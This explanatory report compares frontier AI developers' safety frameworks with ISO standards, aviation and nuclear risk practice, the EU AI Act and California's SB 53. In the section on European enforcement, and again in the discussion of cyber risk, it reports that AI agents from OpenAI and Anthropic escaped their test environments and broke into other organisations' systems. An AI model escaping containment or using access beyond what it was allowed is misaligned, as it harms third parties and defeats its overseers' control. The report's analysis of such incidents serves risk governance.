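# Gap analyses of frontier AI safety frameworks against established risk-management standards

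## Safety frameworks, risk-management standards and what a gap analysis does

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that develops the most capable AI models sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from them. These risks typically include help with building a biological weapon and automated attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers' titles for these policies include responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier safety framework.

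Other industries have managed catastrophic risk for far longer than the AI industry has, and much of what they learned is now recorded in international standards. Several research groups have compared safety frameworks with those standards through gap analysis, which lists what a standard calls for that an organisation lacks.

These groups work mostly from the published text, which limits what they can conclude. A close reading establishes what a developer has promised. It gives some evidence on whether the promises would control the risk if kept, and almost none on whether the developer keeps them.

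### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks centre on an if-then rule. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises to apply certain safeguards once a model has it. The level of capability that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One way for a model to reach the higher "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

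In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and sorted their contents under nine headings. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could use to run the model without the developer's controls. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment and nine said when or how often tests take place. Only eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing in a way that brings out a model's full capabilities. The comparison counts topics, so a vague sentence on halting development counts the same as a detailed procedure for it.

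The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common. Google DeepMind's framework adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are serious harms, but most are not the kind of catastrophe the other developers' frameworks address.

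The frameworks also cover governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together whether safeguards are sufficient, and the officer shares plans with the board. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee has an oversight role.

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed the status of all twenty in December 2025. Twelve had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.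 Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

Developers often revise their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. Any gap analysis therefore applies to a particular version, and some of the best-known analyses examine versions that developers have since replaced.

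### The ISO 31000 process

Most of these comparisons start from ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It sets out principles, a process for handling risks, and an organisational framework that keeps the process running. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares this process with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of the examples below come from the 2025 texts of those frameworks.

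The process begins with *scope, context and criteria*, where an organisation decides which systems to assess, who will use them and where, and how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For example, an AI developer might decide before any testing that it will not release a model that helps novices make a known biological agent unless strong safeguards are in place. Scope is hard to define for general-purpose models because they have no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is clearer when a developer uses a model inside its own company.

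*Risk identification* means finding, recognising and describing risks, including their sources and possible consequences. Meta does part of this through threat modelling. Its staff describe how different attackers might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and hold workshops with outside experts to find scenarios they have missed.

In *risk analysis*, the organisation estimates how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be, accounting for its existing controls and for uncertainty. AI developers rely heavily on model evaluations for this, which are tests of what a model can do. Microsoft, for example, first looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and carries out a deeper assessment if it finds them.

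In *risk evaluation*, the organisation compares the results of its analysis with the criteria it set at the start and decides what to do. This is different from model evaluation, despite the similar name. Meta's framework gives three possible outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. An organisation may also decide that it needs more analysis, an option Anthropic's policy mentions.

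In *risk treatment*, the organisation changes the risk by removing its source, making the event less likely or reducing the damage. It then decides whether the residual risk, the part that remains, is acceptable, and treats the risk further if it is not. For example, a developer might add a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens, measure how many harmful requests still get through, and strengthen the filter before release.

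Some activities continue throughout these steps. The organisation monitors and reviews its risks, for example by watching for new ways to bypass a model's filters after release. It communicates and consults, as Anthropic does when it asks internal and external experts to comment on its report of a model's capabilities. It also records what it did and why, so that a later reader can trace a release decision to the test results behind it.

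The organisational framework covers how the company manages risk as a whole, rather than any one risk. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and a separate body is accountable for overseeing how management does so. The organisation has to provide enough staff and money, review its arrangements and keep improving them. ISO's use of the word "framework" can be confusing, because a developer's safety framework usually describes both the risk-management process (thresholds, tests, safeguards) and the organisation (officers, boards, updates). The better gap analyses check for both, because a developer can have good tests but no one with clear authority to act on them.

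### Guidance and certifiable standards

ISO 31000 covers all kinds of risk, including financial risk, and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That effect can be good or bad. Safety standards define risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The difference affects what a study will count as a gap. Under ISO 31000, a developer that buys insurance against lawsuits over misuse of its model has treated a risk, because it has transferred part of a possible loss to someone else. But the insurance doesn't make anyone outside the company safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by taking the order of steps from ISO 31000 and giving priority on content to a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. It leaves out treatments, such as transfer and acceptance, that do not themselves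 reduce harm.

| Standard | Subject | Kind of document | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Any risk, in any organisation | Guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management for AI, on the model of ISO 31000 | Guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Safety aspects of products and systems | Guidance for people who write standards | No |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for medical devices | Requirements | Usually within an audit of the maker's quality system |
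| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system for AI | Requirements | Yes |

ISO/IEC 23894 is the closest of these to a ready-made AI version of ISO 31000. For instance, it advises organisations to collect public information on comparable systems on the market. But like ISO/IEC 42001, it was written mainly with narrow AI systems in mind, which do one job in a known setting.

The two safety documents, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, are more specific about harm. Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. It also separates evaluating risk before safeguards from evaluating it afterward. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only if it systematically examines how the differences between the two could lead to hazardous situations. AI developers do something similar when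 they rely on results from an earlier model, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell from the frameworks whether anyone carries out that check.

Of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest for a developer to be certified against. An outside auditor checks whether the company has the required policies, roles, reviews and corrective procedures for its AI work, and whether it follows them. Certification does not establish whether a particular model is safe to release, and a company can be certified without having set a threshold for biological weapons.

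### How aviation uses a gap analysis

Aviation has its own kind of management system, the safety management system (SMS). The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides an SMS into four components containing twelve elements. Safety policy sets aims and accountability, safety risk management finds and controls hazards, safety assurance checks that the controls work and keep working, and safety promotion covers training and communication. An airline or airport that adopts an SMS carries out a gap analysis early on. Its staff record what the organisation already has for each required element, then plan how to add what is missing, with deadlines and people responsible. They can check manuals and incident records and ask their colleagues. A researcher who applies the same method to an AI developer's published framework usually has no such access,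 so an empty entry may mean that the developer lacks a practice or only that it never wrote the practice down.

### Legal weight in Europe and California

Safety frameworks were voluntary for their first few years, and a gap in one had few formal consequences. Two laws, one in Europe and one in California, have changed this. Both affect what a framework contains, and California's also penalises a developer for departing from its own framework.

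The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets stated criteria. Some of these criteria resemble those in a risk-management standard. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in the framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the allocation requirement partly through practice in other safety-critical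 industries and turns it into a checklist. A gap analysis against such a checklist comes close to a compliance review.

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

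OpenAI and Anthropic soon drew closer attention because AI agents from both companies had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating the two companies, both of which have signed the Code. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded that it applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

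On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what had since been corrected (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). A few days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The "investigation" in the October headlines may therefore have meant these requests rather than a formal proceeding.

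California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

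A developer can be penalized for breaching its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a breach. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, since a promise to consider a pause "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a stated test score.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law requires developers to show alignment with national and international standards and to review their frameworks every year. The statute's wording is softer, asking a developer to describe how it "approaches" each listed topic. A developer could probably comply and still leave out much of what ISO 31000 recommends.

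As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, still found that these frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

Checking compliance is the weaker part of California's scheme. In an advocacy paper, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that partly address this gap. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state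 registry of AI auditors, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

California is still in the early stages of implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists choices the state faces, including how detailed frameworks should be, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes. The first regular public evidence of how the law is working should come from two annual state reports, one on safety incidents and one on reports from employees. The law firm ZwillGen says state officials must produce these from January 2027.

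## How practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance became a yardstick for AI developers

ISO 31000 describes how an organisation should manage risk but lets the organisation decide how much risk to accept. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have set numerical limits. In February 2025, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, proposed that AI developers do the same. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) combines methods from those industries and from finance with tests and safeguards that AI developers already used. Researchers have since drawn 65 scoring criteria from the framework, and some of the scores that developers now receive are based on them.

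The outline comes from a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who found that most industries follow the same five steps, which closely match the ISO 31000 process. Campos and colleagues regrouped these steps and followed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in making governance a separate component, reasoning that AI has little regulation and its risk practices are young.

### Finding risks and tracing how they cause harm

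A developer starts with known risks, using published collections such as the AI Risk Repository. It may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must record its reasons.

Unknown risks are harder to identify. An aircraft maker can go through a design part by part and ask how each might fail, but an AI developer can't work out a model's abilities from its design in the same way. Campos and colleagues therefore rely on open-ended red teaming, in which staff and outside experts probe a model for dangers without a fixed list of categories. In their example, a developer might have assumed that a model could help with a biological weapon only through what it learned in training. Once users can paste long documents into a prompt, the model can also draw on information in those documents, and the developer has to revise its assessment.

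For the most serious risks, the developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how something the AI can do leads to harm. This technique comes from probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power and aviation. Engineers draw event trees, which start with an event such as a burst pipe and trace what happens as each safeguard works or fails. They also draw fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. With a probability at each branch, they can calculate how often a sequence should occur. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), nuclear analysts take those probabilities from historical data, component tests and expert judgement, and can cover thousands of scenarios.

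In the AI version, the sequence starts with a model's capability or tendency and often involves people who want to do harm. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 review of open problems describes a criminal group that attacks small businesses with ransomware and uses AI to collect email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. AI might make each step faster or more likely to succeed. Human attackers are a large change from the nuclear version because, unlike a pump, they look for ways around safeguards.

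### How much risk is acceptable

The scheme centres on the risk tolerance, the most risk a developer commits to accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period, such as less than a given percentage chance of a given amount of damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer may describe the harmful event in words and give its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

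Aviation provides the best-known precedent. In guidance from 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration set a limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Such failures should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so for a single aircraft that never lands the limit works out as:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114,155 years

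With a thousand aircraft in the air at all times, the same rate would allow one such failure about every 114 years.

The aviation limit applies to each hour flown, so the number of failures it permits grows with traffic while the risk on any one flight stays the same. The examples for AI use a year instead, which leaves open whether the limit covers one developer or all of them together. If ten developers each ran a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, but for now they leave each developer to set its own. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert workshop at Oxford, likewise notes that most discussion looks at one company at a time, while the public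 bears the risk from all of them.

Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. For risks between these limits, safety engineers commonly apply the principle that an operator must reduce them as low as reasonably practicable. Campos and colleagues chose a single limit, as in aviation, so their scheme does not separately require a developer to keep reducing a risk already within its tolerance.

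They would prefer regulators to set that risk tolerance through a democratic process. When they wrote, no regulator had done so and no developer had stated a tolerance of this kind. Until regulators act, they want developers to consult the public, publish a figure and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They argue that a developer already accepts some level of risk whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough, and that outsiders currently cannot tell what that level is.

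### Turning the tolerance into tests and safeguards

No test of a model produces a yearly probability of disaster, so developers need measurable substitutes. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high the risk is, such as a score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that get past a filter. Banks use both kinds of indicator to manage operational risk. The rule linking the two comes from AI developers' own frameworks. If a model reaches a certain KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet a matching KCI threshold.

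The risk model links the tolerance and the two thresholds, so fixing any two determines the third. A developer that wants to release a more capable model without accepting more risk needs stronger safeguards. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer mostly has to limit the model's capabilities. If it can't meet the required KCI threshold, it must pause development until it can.

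The paper's fictional example uses Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. If a model scores 60%, the developer must protect it to security level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades how well a company guards its model against theft. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage under 1% a year. (The paper has damages "below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".) The example is incomplete because protection against theft does not stop criminals from using the model through an ordinary account.

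The full scheme covers that case, because it includes three kinds of safeguard:

- *Containment* controls who can get hold of the model. Most of it is conventional information security, but for a model that acts on its own it also means confining the model itself.
- *Deployment measures* limit what users can do with the model. They include filters, safety training and checks on who the customer is, a practice familiar from banking.
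- *Assurance processes* would provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing a catastrophe will not do so, for example by examining its internal workings for signs of deception.

The last of these has no ready equivalent in other industries. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. They therefore ask developers for a credible plan to create one, with its assumptions spelled out.

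They also changed the timing of risk management, because an AI model might cause harm while its developer is still training it, whereas an aircraft's safety risks mostly begin when it starts flying. Developers must therefore track both kinds of indicator during training and after release. They must repeat their tests after set increases in computing power, and also at set time intervals because new tools and techniques can make a finished model more capable. They should have their risk models, risk tolerance and thresholds ready before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

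### Who decides and who checks

For governance, Campos and colleagues draw mainly on banks and stock-market companies. One of their main sources is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a US body that publishes guidance on company-wide risk management.

| Part of governance | What the scheme calls for | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A named senior manager who owns each risk, a risk committee, rules for go/no-go decisions and a route for urgent ones | COSO guidance |
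| Advice and challenge | A chief risk officer who runs the process but owns no risks, with a central risk team | Company-wide risk departments |
| Culture | Leaders who set the tone, and staff who can report problems without retaliation | European Central Bank on risk culture; "just culture" in aviation |
| Oversight | A board committee for audit or risk | US law on listed companies; risk committees in financial firms |
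| Audit | Internal auditors who report to the board's audit committee, and outside specialists | Stock-exchange rules; audits of financial statements |
| Transparency | Publication of risks, governance arrangements and incidents | Annual reports of listed companies |

The separation between risk owners and the chief risk officer matters most when a deadline is close. A manager responsible for shipping a model has reasons to judge its risks leniently, so someone without that responsibility should be able to challenge the judgement.

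Some of these practices change when applied to AI. Listed companies tell investors about risks to the company, and Campos and colleagues want AI developers to also report the risks their products pose to society. Outside auditors would test models for dangerous capabilities instead of checking accounts. A body other than the board can also provide oversight, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.

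### A worked example

The following figures are invented, to show how the parts fit together. A developer decides that it will accept less than a 1% chance a year that its model contributes to cyberattacks causing more than $500 million in damage. Its risk model puts the chance at 10% for a model that has reached the KRI threshold and has no safeguards. The safeguards must therefore cut the risk at least tenfold:

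10% ÷ 10 = 1%

A tenfold cut only brings the developer to its limit, so it needs somewhat more than that, plus a margin for error.

A KCI threshold that requires a filter to block 90% of harmful requests would cut the risk tenfold only if every attacker gave up after one attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. Holding that chance to 10% would require a filter that lets through only about 1% of attempts.

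Filters also don't stop someone who steals the model and runs it elsewhere. If theft accounts for two of the original ten percentage points, even a perfect filter would leave the risk at 2%, twice the tolerance, so the developer would also need a KCI threshold for containment.

The 1% and the $500 million are choices, so nobody has to estimate them. A developer can measure the test score, although a poorly designed test may understate what the model can do. The developer can also measure how often known attacks get past the filter, but knows less about how well it will stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

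Nobody can yet reliably estimate the 10% risk without safeguards, the share of it that comes from theft, or how much a given filter reduces it. An error in the 10% changes the result proportionally. If the true figure were 30%, safeguards that cut the risk tenfold would leave 3% instead of 1%. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance.

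### Where the scheme goes beyond ISO 31000

An organisation can set non-numerical risk criteria under ISO 31000. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk-management standards accept words, rough scales or figures, depending on the purpose. The EU's Code of Practice similarly lets a developer that signs it describe a risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact.

A developer that defined in words which combinations of likelihood and severity it will not accept, and applied that rule consistently, would therefore have no gap on this point under ISO 31000. It would still lack a proper risk tolerance under the Campos scheme, which requires a numerical probability even when the harm is described in words.

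The scheme is also stricter than ISO 31000. The standard lists stopping an activity as one of several ways to treat a risk, but Campos and colleagues require a developer to halt if it misses a KCI threshold. They also want independent third parties to vet the developer's test methods and run their own tests. A low score against their scheme is therefore weak evidence that a developer has ignored ISO 31000.

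### Does the yardstick transfer to AI?

Critics can object that numerical limits work in aviation because of conditions that AI lacks. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, for a defined purpose, and investigators study the accidents. AI developers replace their models within months, and customers use those models for tasks as varied as homework and software engineering.

Ziosi and colleagues describe several of these difficulties. A model's uses are so varied that its developer can't list all the conditions in which it must be safe. Historical data are scarce for the rare, severe events that safety frameworks address. Many developers also judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline keeps rising, each new model can look acceptable while the total risk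 grows. Under these conditions, a precise risk figure may make a guess look more reliable than it is.

Deliberate misuse further weakens the comparison. Aviation's billion-hour limit covers failures of the aircraft's own systems, not sabotage, but many of the catastrophes in AI safety frameworks begin with someone who intends to cause them.

Supporters of the scheme have three main replies. These come largely from the people who designed the yardstick, because SaferAI staff wrote or helped write most of the work behind them.

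#### Expert elicitation

Where data are lacking, a developer can ask experts for estimates in a structured way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear analysts have done this for decades. AI risk estimates rely more on expert judgment, because nuclear experts fill gaps between accident records and component tests, while AI experts have to estimate most of the link between a test score and real harm.

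The most substantial trial so far shows how hard that is. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, the experts estimated how the risk would change as AI models solved harder test tasks. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, discussed their reasoning with the group, then estimated again.

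The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks got harder, and the harder tasks are the ones that matter to developers of more advanced models. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

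Human estimates were too slow and expensive to collect for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Elicitation shows that people can produce estimates without accident statistics, but these estimates are too uncertain to show that a developer has stayed under a 1% limit.

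#### Risk modelling

Risk modelling answers the problem of undefined uses better. A developer doesn't need to foresee everything people will do with a model if it can pick a representative set of attackers, targets and methods and study those. In the cyber study, the expected yearly loss from each scenario is the product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

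Breaking the risk up in this way lets experts see where they disagree and which step a safeguard should target. It also compounds their errors. If each of the four estimates is double what it should be, the overall estimate is sixteen times too high, an error larger than the tenfold cut in the worked example.

The study also leaves out KCIs, which the Campos scheme needs. Murray and colleagues connected KRIs to harm, but they assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, because determined users could still get around most safeguards. They could add a factor for safeguards later.

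The study's result also can't be compared directly with the tolerance in the example, because the study gives a range of expert opinion about the *average* yearly loss, while the tolerance limits the chance of a very large loss in any one year. An average of $50 million could mean losses of about that size every year, or a 2% chance each year of a $2.5 billion loss, and only the second breaches the tolerance. Murray and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

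Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity well suited to quantitative risk estimates because the field has mature methods and incident-reporting systems, and because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 added some incident data, but a handful of incidents is little basis for estimating the yearly chance of a $500 million loss. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so widely that even their severity is hard to estimate.

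#### Scenario-based tolerances

The remaining reply is to describe the unacceptable outcome in words. In the version Campos and colleagues propose, a developer no longer has to put a figure on the damage but must still estimate how likely the event is, which is usually harder.

Where estimates have unacceptably large margins of error, Caputo and colleagues propose defining risk levels by scenarios, with the full harmful event as the highest level and partial versions of it below. If that also fails, they would use capability thresholds, which are close to what developers' frameworks already contain. These fallbacks fit the state of knowledge about AI, but they give up most of what made aviation attractive as a model.

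That may be less of a retreat than it appears, because nuclear safety doesn't rest on probabilities alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains that engineers also use deterministic analysis, in which they study a limited set of accidents and rely on conservative design instead of estimates of likelihood. Developers' if-then rules resemble this approach, since they attach fixed safeguards to a fixed trigger. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these rules often lack a safety margin to allow for weak tests or failing safeguards. A developer could add one without knowing the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

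The objection therefore applies to some parts of the yardstick much more than others. A company can name a risk owner, appoint an independent auditor or open its models to outside testers without any accident statistics. It can also state a risk tolerance, because that is a decision about how much risk it will accept. Proving that a model stays within that tolerance requires measurements that nobody can yet make reliably, even for cyberattacks, so a developer that offers no such proof may be no further from meeting the standard than other developers.

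## Comparing frameworks with ISO standards and official guidance, clause by clause

A developer could fall far short of the aviation and nuclear benchmark and still follow the ISO standards closely. In an October 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, Ziosi and colleagues compare the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the ISO standards and describe the differences qualitatively.

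Ziosi and colleagues chose these five frameworks because they were among the oldest and most established, and say the choice implies nothing about quality. Most of the clauses come from ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. They used Guide 51 and ISO 14971 where a safety standard was more specific, and took their definitions from ISO 31073, ISO's vocabulary of risk management. They left out ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard, because it governs how a company runs its AI work as a whole, and risk management is only one part of that.

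The memo covers six topics: the organisation's arrangements for managing risk, risk criteria, risk identification, risk analysis, risk evaluation and risk treatment. Under each, Ziosi and colleagues summarise the relevant parts of the standards, give examples from the frameworks and advise on what a future standard for frontier AI should contain. They write for standards drafters as much as for developers, so they look for shortcomings in both the standards and the frameworks. They do not score the frameworks or list which developer meets which clause.

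### Words that mean different things

Developers rarely define risk. OpenAI comes closest with "marginal risk", the risk a model poses compared with a baseline, and Microsoft's wording implies the same idea. A developer using this definition and a safety engineer using Guide 51 can disagree about the same test result without either being mistaken. Suppose a model is good at writing phishing emails, but three rival models already on the market are just as good. Its marginal risk is close to zero, but the engineer would count the probability and severity of the harm people could do with it, regardless of the other models.

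Relative measures of risk have a precedent in safety regulation. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 review of open problems cites a principle from European transport that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This principle works when everyone agrees on what the state of the art is. AI developers do not, so a framework that relies on marginal risk leaves a gap unless it names its baseline and explains the choice.

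Developers also filter risks before they assess them. Ziosi and colleagues report that OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's test is similar but omits "measurable". ISO 31000 has no such filter. A gradual and reversible harm, such as students learning less because they rely on a chatbot, would probably fail both developers' tests. A company following ISO 31000 could still record that harm and then decide it was tolerable.

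*Scope and context* pose a different problem because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The memo doesn't settle how developers should deal with this, but it suggests drawing information from contracts with the companies that build on a model and from monitoring how people use it after release.

Responsibility is just as hard to divide. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation works out its own role, such as provider, producer or customer of AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out in the 2026 review that Google and Microsoft are both producers and providers, and that a customer that retrains a model for its own purposes starts to look like a producer. If a software company adapts a developer's model and connects it to hospital records, each company might assess only its own part and miss risks that arise from combining them. No standard method exists for listing such dependencies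 or assigning responsibility for them. When a framework covers little about context, some of the fault therefore lies with standards written for a product with one maker and one use.

Developers use *evaluation* to mean a model test, whereas ISO uses it to mean a comparison with risk criteria. The shared word obscures a step that ISO expects between the two, in which the organisation estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers tend to skip this estimate and compare test results directly with a capability threshold. If a model scores 70% on a virology test and the threshold is 60%, the developer knows that the model has exceeded the threshold, but not how much more likely an attack has become or how many people it might kill.

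Ziosi and colleagues add that developers who combine several methods, such as tests and threat models, often do not make clear how much each one counts. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) supports the broader finding, noting that in many cases frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

Many frameworks also combine Guide 51's separate judgements of risk before and after safeguards. An organisation needs the first to choose safeguards and the second to decide whether to release the product. Without the second, a developer could install a filter, confirm that it is running and release the model without checking whether enough harmful requests still get through to matter.

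Ziosi and colleagues call this separation uncommon and cite Microsoft as an example of a developer that makes it. Elsewhere in the memo, they mention that Meta assesses the risk left after its safeguards before deciding on release, and that OpenAI has a plan for establishing whether its safeguards are sufficient. Both practices come close to the second judgement in Guide 51, so the separation may be more common among the five developers than the memo's discussion of Guide 51 suggests.

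### Where the frameworks go further

Some of the gaps are in the standards rather than the frameworks. Guide 51 has detailed instructions for analysing risk but nothing on a quick first screen, such as Microsoft's check for leading indicators of a dangerous capability or the similar initial assessment in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Such a screen is useful because realistic tests of dangerous capabilities are often slow and expensive, especially when they need many qualified participants. However, it can miss a dangerous model, which would then not get the more detailed analysis.

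Developers have also made their tests more realistic. Google DeepMind tests models with extra software, known as scaffolding, to approximate the form customers will use. Meta tests whether risks would stay within its thresholds under the kind of release it plans. Ziosi and colleagues found neither practice in earlier AI risk-management standards.

*Third-party testing* is a less clear-cut case. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluations and outside stress-testing of its safeguards, which the memo describes as rare in risk-management standards. But the 2026 review notes that IEC 31010, a standard on risk-assessment techniques, calls for independent review to verify and validate an analysis. Unlike outside testing, such a review can be done on paper, without trying to break the product.

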